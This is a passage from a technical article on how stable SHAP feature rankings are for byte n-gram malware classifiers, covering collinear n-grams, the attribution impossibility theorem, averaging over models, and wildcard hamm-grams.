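$$1 - \frac{6 \times 250}{47 \times 2208} = 0.986$$

Suppose instead that the top five features keep their ranks and the other 42, none of which matters much, are shuffled at random. The correlation drops to about 0.29. Spearman correlation gives a move from 1st to 6th the same weight as a move from 40th to 45th, and most features rank far from the top. The problem is much worse with thousands of n-grams.

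*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that feature rankings were more stable overall than among the features it introduced. The study ranked features by SHAP in each of five cross-validation folds, which have overlapping training samples but different test sets. On three collections of network traffic, the average correlation between the folds' rankings was 0.94, 0.91 and 0.84. Among the 7 to 12 new features, it was only 0.57 to 0.66, partly because some of them use the same inputs and swap ranks between folds.

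The clearest example is *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, in which Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. The data had 5,964 shipments and 47 features. The features are somewhat like a row of n-grams, since 43 of them are 0 or 1, such as whether the destination is Nigeria. Balfaqih and Arief ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value for each of 20 seeds and compared the rankings for all 190 pairs of seeds. Each seed also changed how the data was split, so the results combine the effects of the seed, the training sample and the shipments explained.

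Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92. The two tree ensembles, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79. But the ensembles had the most stable top five features, with average Jaccard overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.38 for a small neural network. Their full rankings were less stable because features that hardly matter came out in a different order each time. Choosing a model by correlation would therefore have ruled out the two with the most stable top features.

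Balfaqih and Arief then averaged each model's importance scores over the seeds and compared the models with one another. The correlations were high, between 0.83 and 0.98, but the mean top-5 overlap was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.11 to 1. Random lists would average about 0.06, so the models agree more than chance would predict, but they often rank different features highest for the same shipments. The linear model and the two smaller neural networks rely heavily on destination and product type, while the largest network and the ensembles rely more on quantity, price, weight and value. All six models are between 83.3% and 86.8% accurate.

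The explainer doesn't seem to cause these differences. Replacing the top five SHAP features with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features, so the rankings pick out features that the models use. Balfaqih and Arief recommend acting on features that lead in every model, and treating a feature that leads in only one model as a hypothesis to check against knowledge of freight. An analyst working with n-grams would have to decode the feature before checking it.

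### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" in a different sense in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They treat an explanation as a set of features that is enough to produce the prediction when everything else is masked, and call it stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. In one of their examples, a model recognises a loggerhead turtle from the highlighted patches of a photograph, but returns "coral reef" when three more patches are added.

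Let α be the selected features, and let x ⊙ α be the input with all the others set to zero. The stability rate at radius r is

$$\tau_r = \Pr\bigl[f(x \odot \alpha') = f(x \odot \alpha)\bigr]$$

where f gives the predicted class and α' is a random selection that contains α and at most r more features. *Hard* stability requires the prediction to survive every such addition, which is rarely feasible to check. *Soft* stability asks only how often it survives, and random sampling can answer that. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to test

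$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random additions. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, N is 738, however many features the model has. If the prediction survives all of just 59 additions, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it.

Jin and colleagues found that this measure separates explanation methods well for image models, where LIME and SHAP did best, and less clearly for a language model. For n-gram features, the additions are best sampled only from sequences that the file contains. A sequence that the file lacks already has the value 0, so adding it to the explanation changes nothing. Suppose a file contains 300 of 8,867 sequences, and the explanation consists of five of those. If ten features were added at random from all the others, the masked row would stay exactly the same about seven times in ten. The prediction could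 not change in those cases, so the rate would be high for that reason alone.

The guarantee covers one model, one input and one explanation. Twenty retrained models could each have a stability rate of 100% for a given file and still highlight twenty different sets of sequences. The rate can show an analyst whether the highlighted sequences are enough to account for a prediction, but testing whether the same sequences will be highlighted next month requires retraining the model.

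### A minimum protocol

For a byte n-gram classifier that takes minutes or hours to train, the following is affordable.

1. **Fix the test files** before any training, with some from every family, and explain the same ones each time.
2. **Choose k** before looking at the rankings. It should be the number of features that someone will decode or act on. Compute the overlap for 2k as well, to see whether features that drop out have fallen far.
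3. **Check the explainer.** Explain one model five times with different background samples. If the top k changes noticeably, use larger samples. Linear models and tree ensembles often allow exact SHAP values for a given background, which removes the sampling noise.
4. **Train 20 models that differ only in the seed**, and confirm that the seed changes something. Five models will reveal gross instability but cannot rule out much.
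5. **Train 20 more on random 80% samples** of the training files, with the seed fixed and the n-grams selected afresh each time. If another type of model is about as accurate, train that too.
6. **Report each source of variation separately.** Give the models' accuracy, the mean and lowest top-k overlap beside the chance level, and the number of runs in which each listed feature made the top k. Add the flip rate for any two features whose order matters to the argument. The 190 pairs from 20 models are not 190 independent measurements, since each model appears in 19 of them, so their spread is not a margin of error.

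## Why overlapping n-grams share or swap credit

Suppose every program in a malware family contains the same 64 bytes of code. If the features are 6-grams, that code produces 59 of them. If these occur nowhere else, each file contains either all 59 or none, so a model could make the same predictions using any one of them. How the credit divides among the 59 depends on the type of model and sometimes on chance.

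### Counting the windows

A run of L bytes contains L − n + 1 overlapping n-grams. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* gives the example of the four bytes DEADBEEF, which contain the 2-grams DEAD, ADBE and BEEF. The 12-letter name VirtualAlloc contains seven 6-grams, four of which are among the top fifteen features in Briguglio and Saad's random forest.

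Neighbouring 6-grams share five bytes, so they mostly occur in the same files. Their columns are identical if neither occurs without the other, but more often one appears in a few files that lack the other. For example, "irtual" is also part of VirtualFree, so its column has some 1s that the column for "ualAll" lacks. Sequences that do not overlap can also have identical columns, for instance if every program in a family includes the same library.

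The usual ways of choosing n-grams leave these copies in. Briguglio and Saad scored each n-gram separately, and n-grams with identical columns get identical scores, so they are all kept or all dropped. Picking the most frequent n-grams, as Raff and colleagues do for their production detector, has the same effect. In KiloGrams, Raff and colleagues thin out the copies with a rule that keeps about one n-gram in n/4, rounded up. For 8-byte n-grams that is one in two, so a common stretch of 64 bytes still produces about 28 features.

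### What models do with identical columns

Take a linear model with m identical columns, whose weights are w₁ to wₘ. In any file the columns all have the same value x, so together they add (w₁ + … + wₘ)x to the score. Only the total weight, S, affects the predictions. The training files therefore give no reason to prefer one way of dividing S over another, and the outcome depends on the penalty, a term that developers add to discourage large weights. Here are four ways for two columns to reach a total of 3:

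| Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 and −1 | 17 | 5 |

With a squared penalty, the even split is cheapest. This holds for any number of columns, because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j^2 = \frac{S^2}{m} + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w_j - \frac{S}{m}\right)^2$$

and the last sum is zero only if every weight equals S/m. Retraining on the same files gives the same even split, so the ranking is stable, but the credit is diluted. If 59 columns share a total weight of 5, each gets 0.085, and none of them will come anywhere near the top of the list.

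An absolute-value penalty (the lasso) leaves the split undetermined, since every division of S into nonnegative weights has the same penalty. In lecture notes on high-dimensional data, Breheny points out that coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, can give different lasso estimates when the features are reordered. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the solution is unique with probability one if the features have continuous distributions, but columns of 0s and 1s don't meet that condition. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) combined the lasso penalty with the squared penalty and found that strongly correlated features then tend to enter or leave the model together. Adding any amount of squared penalty makes the split unique.

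In a neural network, the split of credit between identical columns depends on the random starting weights, which change with the seed. The training update for a weight between an input and a hidden unit is proportional to the input's value, so identical columns get identical updates. If one column's weight starts 0.02 above another's, it will still be 0.02 above when training ends, unless a penalty shrinks the difference.

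A random forest trains its trees separately and usually considers a random selection of columns at each split, so different splits use different copies. Caraker and colleagues argue that the copies' shares of the credit even out as the number of trees grows, though they did not test this. Briguglio and Saad's forest fits this pattern, with four pieces of VirtualAlloc in its top fifteen features. The other three pieces either ranked lower or were not among the features.

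In boosted trees, such as those XGBoost builds, two identical columns tie at every split. A program that breaks ties by column order will give all the credit to one of them. The ranking then looks stable, but the choice is arbitrary, because reordering the columns would give the credit to the other.

Credit is less predictable when columns are nearly identical. Suppose sequences A and B both occur in the same 500 files of one family, but A also occurs in three files from other families, and B in three different ones. If each tree trains on a random 80% of the files, the sequence that occurs in fewer sampled files from other families separates the family better. The seed determines the sample, so it also determines which sequence the first tree uses.

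### Six equal weights

Briguglio and Saad's regression seems to contain a group of identical columns. These are the fifteen largest weights in its classifier for the Kelihos_ver3 family:

| Weight | 6-gram |
|---|---|
| 4.39 | 00008B5DE43B |
| 3.79 | 034C6F61644C |
| 3.53 | 0083C4088B4D |
| 3.17 | 000F84700100 |
| 2.90 | 000F859D0000 |
| 2.31 | 0A0100008B45 |
| 2.11 | 0F85CC010000 |
| 1.51 | E8000000895D |
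| 1.37 | 00000083FEFF |
| 0.6438606978376447 | 930644697370 ("Disp") |
| 0.6438606978376447 | 0C0747657444 ("GetD") |
| 0.6438606978376447 | 074765744443 ("GetDC") |
| 0.6438606978376447 | 060747657444 ("GetD") |
| 0.6438606978376447 | 000C07476574 ("Get") |
| 0.6438606978376447 | 000607476574 ("Get") |

The last six weights are equal to sixteen digits, most likely because the six columns are identical. This is a strong inference, though Briguglio and Saad do not comment on the equal weights. Their software stopped training once an iteration improved the error by less than 0.0001, which would not normally fix a weight to sixteen digits, so weights this close almost certainly went through the same arithmetic at every step. They do not name the penalty. They say that strengthening it sets more weights to 0, which describes the lasso, but a squared penalty would split the weight evenly among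 identical columns. Comparing the six columns in the feature table would settle whether they are identical.

Five of the six sequences contain some or all of "GetDC", the name of a Windows function used for drawing on the screen. Three of these five are the 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 six-byte windows of the eight bytes 00 06 07 "GetDC". The other two have 0C in place of 06. The two bytes before a name are probably its hint, so these two sequences may belong to another function whose name begins with "GetD", such as GetDlgItem. The sixth sequence contains "Disp", which probably comes from DispatchMessage. All three functions are in the same Windows library. If every Kelihos_ver3 program imports the same functions from it and no other program in the collection has the same hints, the six columns will be identical, even though "Disp" does not overlap with the rest.

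An analyst reading down the list would probably stop long before these six, because each multiplies the odds that a file belongs to the family by only 1.9. But a file that contains one of them contains them all, and together they multiply the odds by about 48. Their weights sum to 3.86, which would rank second. Without "Disp", the sum is 3.22, which would rank fourth.

Neither sum is quite the weight a single column would get if the other copies were removed. The squared penalty on a total weight of S is S² for a single column but only S²/6 for six columns that share it equally, so copies allow a larger total. The group may also be larger than the table shows, because Briguglio and Saad report that 20 features have weights of about 0.59 or more and the table lists only 15.

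The neural network, trained on the same files, divides the credit differently. Four of the six sequences are in its top fifteen for Kelihos_ver3, at 4th, 6th, 12th and 15th, and the highest of them has about 1.5 times the relevance of the lowest. If the columns are identical, this order came from the random starting weights and contains no information about the malware. The other two sequences would also have been inputs to the network, because identical columns pass the selection together, so they must have ranked below 15th.

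### Faithful, stable and complete

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have three properties at once when features are collinear. They define the properties as follows.

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts A above B whenever the model's attribution for A is larger.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
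- It is *complete* if, for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

The proof needs one assumption, called the Rashomon property: for any two features A and B in the same collinear group, A gets more credit than B in some model, and B gets more credit than A in another.

1. By assumption, there is a model f that gives more credit to A and a model g that gives more credit to B.
2. A complete ranking has to put one above the other. Say it puts A above B.
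3. If the ranking is stable, A is above B for g as well.
4. But a ranking that is faithful to g puts B above A, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts B above A instead, the same argument works with f. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The theorem is true, but it assumes that two models disagree about the order. Given that assumption, no single order can match both, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this step is trivial. The claim that collinear features produce such disagreements needs an argument, and theirs relies on symmetry. Suppose A and B are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping them does not change how well a model can predict. Then for every model that relies mainly on A, there is an equally accurate one that relies mainly on B. If the training procedure treats all columns alike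 and never gives A and B exactly equal credit, each order will occur half the time.

Both conditions can fail. The regression for Kelihos_ver3 apparently gives its six sequences exactly equal weights, so no two models disagree about their order and the theorem does not apply. The problem there is dilution, with credit split among the six sequences. Features can also be highly correlated without being interchangeable. In the breast-cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area swapped ranks 48% of the time. They have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average SHAP values, 0.94 and 0.90. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and they swapped only 2% of the time. In data on 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history never swapped, despite a correlation of 0.86, because age contributed about three times as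 much.

So a high correlation makes a swap possible, and the gap in importance determines how likely it is. Caraker and colleagues estimate the flip rate as

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\text{mean gap}}{\text{standard deviation of the gap}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Perimeter and area have a ratio of about 0.15, which predicts 44%. The formula overestimates the flip rate for many close pairs. For 674 correlated pairs with ratios below 0.5, it predicted an average of 40% and the observed average was 18%. The paper's statement that ranking collinear features "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore right for interchangeable features and too strong for correlated features in general.

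It is unclear how large the gap between two features' true effects must be to prevent swaps. In one experiment, two features had a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.5, with an average effect of 1. They swapped in 40% of trainings. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same correlation and difference, the features never swapped.

Choosing a different attribution method does not generally help. Conditional SHAP fills in unknown features using the values of the known ones, and Caraker and colleagues extend their theorem to it for features with equal effects. Exact copies are an exception. Knowing one copy reveals the other, so adding either to a set of known features changes the average output by the same amount, and their Shapley values are always the same. The drawback is that a column the model never uses gets as much credit as the copy it does use.

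### How lopsided boosted trees become

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose a mechanism that would make boosted trees especially unstable. Each tree trains on the errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree splits on A, it removes some of the signal that A and B share. They argue that A then has a slight advantage in fitting the remaining errors, so later trees tend to use A again and the initially arbitrary choice becomes entrenched.

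Their worked example uses a target that equals A plus noise. Suppose that A and B have variance 1 and correlation r, and that the first step fits A with learning rate η, the fraction of each fit that is added to the model. The remaining error is (1 − η)A plus noise. The gain from using a feature next is its squared covariance with that error:

$$\text{gain}(A) = (1-\eta)^2, \qquad \text{gain}(B) = r^2(1-\eta)^2$$

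A is ahead by a factor of 1/r², or 1.23 when r is 0.9. This does not demonstrate the mechanism, because A was ahead by the same factor before the first step. Only A affects the target, so the example shows boosting staying with the true cause. They concede that when the target depends equally on A and B, this simple kind of boosting alternates between the two, because the feature just used can reduce less of the remaining error. They attribute the concentration in real models to threshold splits, deeper trees and the random selection of columns, which the algebra leaves out.

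The evidence for the mechanism is therefore experimental. Caraker and colleagues tested groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to one model, the top feature's share of the group's credit grew steadily. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among separately trained models and averaged the attributions. In another test, the mean rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938 for a single model of about 15,000 trees and 0.977 for an average over separate models. Correlated features explain at most part of that difference, since the figures were 0.955 and 0.973 with uncorrelated features, and the large model also made worse predictions.

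*The Attribution Impossibility* includes a formula for the size of the effect. The feature that a boosted model picks first should get

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times as much credit as any other feature in its group. The reasoning is that once A is known, only a fraction 1 − r² of B's variance is new, so splits on A and B should occur in the ratio 1 to 1 − r². For r = 0.9 the formula gives 5.3. With two features and 100 splits, the first would get 84 and the second 16. This assumes that attributions are proportional to the number of splits, that all features in a group are equally correlated, and that the first feature captures the whole of the shared signal.

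The last assumption fails for ordinary measurements, because one split only divides the values into high and low. For a normally distributed feature, a single split at the middle captures 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. Caraker and colleagues therefore correct the ratio to

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha r^2}$$

with α ≈ 2/π for trees that have only one split. At r = 0.9 this gives 2.1. They measured the ratio of split counts in XGBoost models with two groups of five features:

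| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Corrected, α = 2/π | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 2.35 |
| Measured, depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

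The corrected formula works fairly well for trees with one split. In deeper trees the ratio hardly depends on correlation, so neither formula fits, and a figure like 5.3 does not describe a typical model. N-grams might be different, because one split fully describes a column of 0s and 1s, which removes the reason for the correction. Their true ratio could be closer to what the original formula gives, but nobody seems to have measured it.

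### How often the order changes

The main experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* used artificial data with 20 features in four groups of five. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models at each level of correlation. At r = 0.9, features in the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons between training runs, while features in different groups did so in under 2%. We would expect this pattern if interchangeable features cause the changes. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, with 10 features and the same correlation, features in the same group changed order only 18.7% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the setup.

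In the breast-cancer data, retraining a neural network made about eight times as many feature pairs unstable as changing the explainer's background sample did. Perimeter and area changed order in 40% of retrainings, but never because of the background sample. Noise in the explainer therefore does not account for the instability.

Among 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that flipped more than 10% of the time. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Part of that difference arises because more features make more pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count. Class imbalance also increases instability. In artificial data with r = 0.8, 7 of 20 pairs within groups were unstable when the two classes were the same size, and all 20 were unstable when one class was at least five times as large as the other. Separating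 a malware family as small as Simda from all the others involves a much greater imbalance.

In the test closest to n-grams, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the weighted frequencies of up to 1,000 words from *20 Newsgroups*, a standard collection of online discussion posts. The average rank correlation between models was 0.905, and only two pairs of words had flip rates above 10%. The most unstable pair, "eternal" and "hell", flipped 18.6% of the time and had a correlation of 0.37. Yet 60% of documents had an unstable top word, and 91% had an unstable top three.

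Those results are compatible, because a word can keep its place in the overall ranking and still lose first place in a particular document, where several words may have almost equal attributions. Few of these words are strongly correlated, so collinearity cannot be the whole explanation. Near-ties are enough to change a local explanation, and byte n-grams would have collinearity as well as near-ties.

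### Why bytes should do worse than words

Every byte in the middle of a file belongs to six different 6-grams, whereas words do not overlap and most pairs of words occur largely in different documents. Programs in a family also share long stretches of code and whole lists of function names, far more exactly than two people's posts share sentences. A collection of n-grams should therefore contain many groups of identical or nearly identical feature columns, some with dozens of members. If a model used one member of a group of six, chosen at random in each training run, two runs would pick the same member only one time in six. The overlap between their top-k features would then be low even if both models had learned the same thing.

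Developers may also soon retrain n-gram detectors more often. Raff and colleagues report that finding the most frequent n-grams took too much computation for them to update their production models regularly. Their new algorithm is up to 35 times faster. Each time a model is updated, the sequences in a group could swap credit again.

The experiments described here did not retrain a model on byte n-grams, so the prediction still needs testing. It may be wrong for some models because exact copies do not always produce flips. A squared penalty gives the copies equal weights, and a fixed tie-breaking rule always gives the same copy all the credit. The seed affects which column gets the credit only when columns are nearly identical, and we don't know how many of those a typical collection has. Counting exact copies is easy and requires no training. Measuring how often nearly identical columns swap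 credit requires repeated training, with flip rates reported separately for overlapping sequences, other correlated sequences and uncorrelated ones.

Whether people can read the features does not affect how often they swap ranks. "Largest perimeter" and "largest area" are readable, yet they swap ranks almost as often as possible. Renaming them 008B4C240C89 and 00E404000000 would change neither the trained models nor how often the ranks change. A byte sequence with no close copy among the features and a clear lead over the next one should keep its rank, even if nobody ever finds out what it does. The instability comes from redundancy, and byte n-grams are highly redundant because each one overlaps with its neighbours.

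## Grouping n-grams and averaging over models

When n-grams are redundant, the one that gets the credit can change from one training run to the next, or the credit can be split among so many that none ranks high. Averaging the attributions over many models reduces the variation between runs but leaves the credit split. If 59 copies each get the credit equally often, each averages about a 59th of the total. Scoring the copies as one group restores the total. An analyst working with overlapping n-grams will probably need both methods, and should group the n-grams before averaging.

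### Three ways to form a group

The simplest rule groups features that occur in the same files, and it needs only the feature table. Sorting the columns finds exact copies, and a correlation threshold finds near copies. Caraker and colleagues group features whose correlation is above 0.5. In a test with 500 features, grouping cut the number of pairs to check from 124,750 to 2,250. Briguglio and Saad's 8,867 sequences form about 39 million pairs, which is still manageable.

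Any threshold will miss some unstable pairs. "Eternal" and "hell", the least stable pair of words in the newsgroup test, have a correlation of 0.37. A threshold can also chain unrelated features together. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, A and C can still be negatively correlated. Requiring every pair in a group to pass the threshold prevents this. The groups also depend on the collection. The "Disp" sequence apparently occurs in exactly the same files as five pieces of other function names, but a new version of Kelihos_ver3 could remove one function and keep the rest.

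A second rule joins n-grams that overlap, such as "irtual" and "rtualA". It needs the byte sequences and preferably their positions, because two sequences can appear to overlap without ever occurring next to each other in a file. This rule would never group "Disp" with the "GetD" sequences. It can also join too many n-grams, because "irtual" overlaps with sequences from VirtualAlloc, VirtualFree and VirtualProtect, and a run of zero bytes overlaps with sequences from nearly everything next to padding.

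The third rule groups n-grams by decoded meaning, so it can find substitutes that never occur together. *Hamm-Grams* (Everett, Raff and Holt, 2026) gives the example of 5529D289E5 and 5531D289E5. Both set a register to zero between the same two instructions, the first by subtracting the register from itself and the second by an exclusive-or. A compiler that prefers one form will rarely produce the other, so the two columns might even be negatively correlated. But someone has to look up what the sequences mean, and a sequence with several meanings belongs to several groups. Grouping by meaning can also discard information that the model uses. For example, a group called "LoadLibrary" would hide the byte in front of the name.

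An analyst who sees the ranking first can abuse all three rules. When scores cannot be negative, every added member raises a group's total, so the analyst can make almost any theme rank first. The group of eight GetProcAddress and VirtualAlloc fragments that accounts for 6.3% of the forest's importance has this problem, because it includes only fragments that had already reached the top fifteen. A fair version would include every 6-gram from either name, however low it ranked. The safest course is to write down the rule before training and compare each group's score with those of random groups of the same size.

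### Scoring a group

The quickest way to score a group is to sum its members' signed attributions. Suppose two identical columns have weights of 4 and −1. Containing the sequence adds 3 to a file's score, which is the signed sum. Adding the absolute values gives 5, which is not the effect on any file. For a global ranking, the analyst should therefore sum the group's attributions within each file, take the absolute value of that sum, and then average over files.

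The alternative is to treat the group as one player in the Shapley formula, so that its members are always known or unknown together. Take a file that contains A, B and C, where A and B form a group, and three possible detectors:

| What the detector does | A and B scored separately, then added | A and B as one player |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 for C, and 0.3 for A or B or both | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Adds 0.6 if C is present with A or B or both | 0.20 | 0.30 |
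| Adds 0.6 only if all three are present | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In the second row, C gets 0.40 when the features are separate because it is indispensable, while A and B can replace each other. When A and B are grouped, the group is as indispensable as C, so each gets half of the 0.6. In the third row, A and B together get two of three equal shares when separate and one of two when grouped. The methods can differ only when two or more members of a group interact with something outside it. They always agree for a linear model if the features are independent, as is usually assumed.

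If n-grams A and B always occur together, it is better to treat them as a single player, because scoring them separately requires the model's output for files that contain A but not B, and no such files exist. But changing a group means recomputing everything. Signed sums, by contrast, can be computed afterwards from saved SHAP values for any grouping, which is convenient but also makes it easy to try groupings until one looks good.

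A group's score can be unstable too. Caraker and colleagues offer template wording for reports that describes a group's total importance as stable and the order inside it as unstable, but they also point out that a group's share of the prediction varies from model to model. Retraining the model and measuring the totals is better than copying that wording.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues call their averaging method DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The full version has five stages.

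1. **Train 200 XGBoost models** with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the features, which forces different models to use different members of a correlated group.
2. **Discard the weak models**, keeping those that score close to the best on validation data.
3. **Pick up to 30 that differ most** in the features they use. Start with the most accurate model, then repeatedly add the one least like any already chosen. This usually yields 10 to 15.
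4. **Compute SHAP values** for each chosen model on the same held-out inputs, and average them feature by feature and input by input.
5. **Check the spread.** For each feature, divide the variation across models by the average importance. A high ratio suggests that the feature is trading credit with others.

Much simpler averaging does nearly as well. The table shows the mean rank correlation between repeated runs of each method:

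| | Artificial data, linear | Artificial data, nonlinear | Breast cancer | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 | 0.811 | 0.376 | 0.840 |
| Average over models that differ only in seed | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.862 | 0.924 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.887 | 0.925 | 0.964 |

In both artificial datasets, features within a group have a correlation of 0.9. Most of the gain comes from averaging itself rather than from how the models are selected. On the breast-cancer data, averaging models picked at random from those that passed stage 2 reached 0.919, so the selection in stage 3 added almost nothing. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models did better than DASH, at 0.976. The single-model figure of 0.376 is low partly because runs could differ in settings as well as seed.

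DASH also divides credit more evenly within correlated groups, but Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly built in, because hiding most columns from each tree spreads the credit. Averaging is less effective on nonlinear data, where models may learn different interactions between features. The average then mixes explanations of models that work differently.

*The Attribution Impossibility* uses the name DASH for any plain average over independently trained models. Its sample program trains 25 XGBoost classifiers, changing only the seed, but it leaves row and column sampling off, XGBoost's default, so all 25 models are identical. Anyone adapting the program should turn sampling on.

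Averaging over models stabilizes feature rankings more than extra computation on a single model does. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that features in the same group switched order 18.7% of the time with one model. Resampling the explained data and averaging that model's SHAP values gave a rate of 18.8%, while averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%. Refusing to rank features whose confidence intervals overlapped gave 3.1%, but left nearly half the pairs unranked.

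An average over models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the detector in use does. In a simulated lending system, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the explanation came from. Averaging gives each applicant one consistent reason, but that reason may be a feature hardly used by the model that refused them. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

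### How many models to average

After averaging, some neighbouring features will still be too close to order. The pairwise Z-test can identify them, and pairs that fail the test should share a rank. The test suits an average over M models because it accounts for the √M reduction in noise that averaging produces. It is a poor guide to whether the next single model will reverse an order.

With five models, the test's threshold should be 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96, which is meant for many models. The test should also correct for the number of pairs compared, because if all 105 pairs among fifteen features were truly tied, about five would still pass by chance.

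Testing pairs is worthwhile even when each feature looks stable by itself. In the breast-cancer data, the spread check in stage 5 lists the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei among the reliable features. Both are important, but their order is the least settled of any pair in the dataset.

To estimate how many models a pair needs, let Δ be the true average gap between the two attributions and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. The gap in an average of M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so if the gaps are roughly normal, the chance that the average puts the pair in the wrong order is

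$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Keeping this below 5% requires Δ√M/σ to be at least 1.645. Squaring gives the formula of Caraker and colleagues:

$$M \geq 2.71 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, that is 2.71/0.04 = 67.75, or 68 models. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

| True gap, in standard deviations | Models needed | Chance that an average of 25 has the wrong order |
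|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.6% |
| 0.33 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 68 | 16% |
| 0.15 | 121 | 23% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 50% |

Even when M is exactly the value the formula requires, two separate averages can disagree up to 9.5% of the time, because either one may be wrong.

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating σ and Δ from a pilot of five models, which is too few. In the earlier example, the mean of the five gaps is 0.63 times their standard deviation, and the formula gives seven models for that ratio. But a ratio estimated from five models has a standard error of about 0.45, so the true ratio could easily be 0.2, which would require 68 models.

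Their summary says that 25 models or more bring the flip rate below 1%. By their own formula, this holds only for gaps of at least 0.47 standard deviations. In credit-card data, two monthly bill amounts still flipped 16% of the time at 25. The largest perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data did worse:

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 47% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

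There were only 50 models, so only one average of 50 is possible, and the zero disagreement does not show that 50 models are enough. The 30% may also be too low, because two sets of 25 drawn at random from the same 50 share about half their models. With a ratio of about 0.15, this pair needs roughly 120 models, and averages over 50 new models would still get the order wrong about 14% of the time. It makes more sense to report a tie unless someone has a reason to care which of the two measurements of nuclear size ranks higher.

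### Merging n-grams before training

N-grams can also be grouped before the model is trained. Everett and colleagues define a hamm-gram as an n-gram in which some positions are wildcards that match any byte. The name comes from Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. With a wildcard, the two ways of setting a register to zero become one feature, 55 ? D2 89 E5.

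Their algorithm extends KiloGrams with a new rule for assigning n-grams to buckets, which tends to put sequences with a small Hamming distance together. Within each of the fullest buckets, it merges the closest pair by putting wildcards where they differ, and repeats until any further merge would exceed the wildcard limit. In the Windows tests, the limit was two wildcards for 8-byte n-grams and four for 16-byte n-grams. It then makes an extra pass through the files to count matches and keeps the most frequent patterns.

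Everett and colleagues tested the result on 4,661 malicious Android apps from 20 families. With 5,000 features, both n-grams and hamm-grams gave a balanced accuracy above 95%. With 500, 8-byte n-grams did barely better than guessing, while hamm-grams of the same length exceeded 80%. Many of the selected n-grams were variants of "SHA1-Digest:" followed by different characters, and one 16-byte hamm-gram replaced them.

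For Windows programs and PDF files, they measured detection at false-alarm rates below 1 in 1,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | 8-byte n-grams | 8-byte hamm-grams | 16-byte n-grams | 16-byte hamm-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs, 10,000 features | 0.580 | 0.605 | 0.557 | 0.585 |
| Windows programs, 100,000 features | 0.684 | 0.746 | 0.600 | 0.694 |
| PDF files, 10,000 features | 0.957 | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.978 |

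In every row, 16-byte hamm-grams match or beat 8-byte n-grams. Longer plain sequences are easier to decode but less accurate, and wildcards seem to restore much of the lost accuracy.

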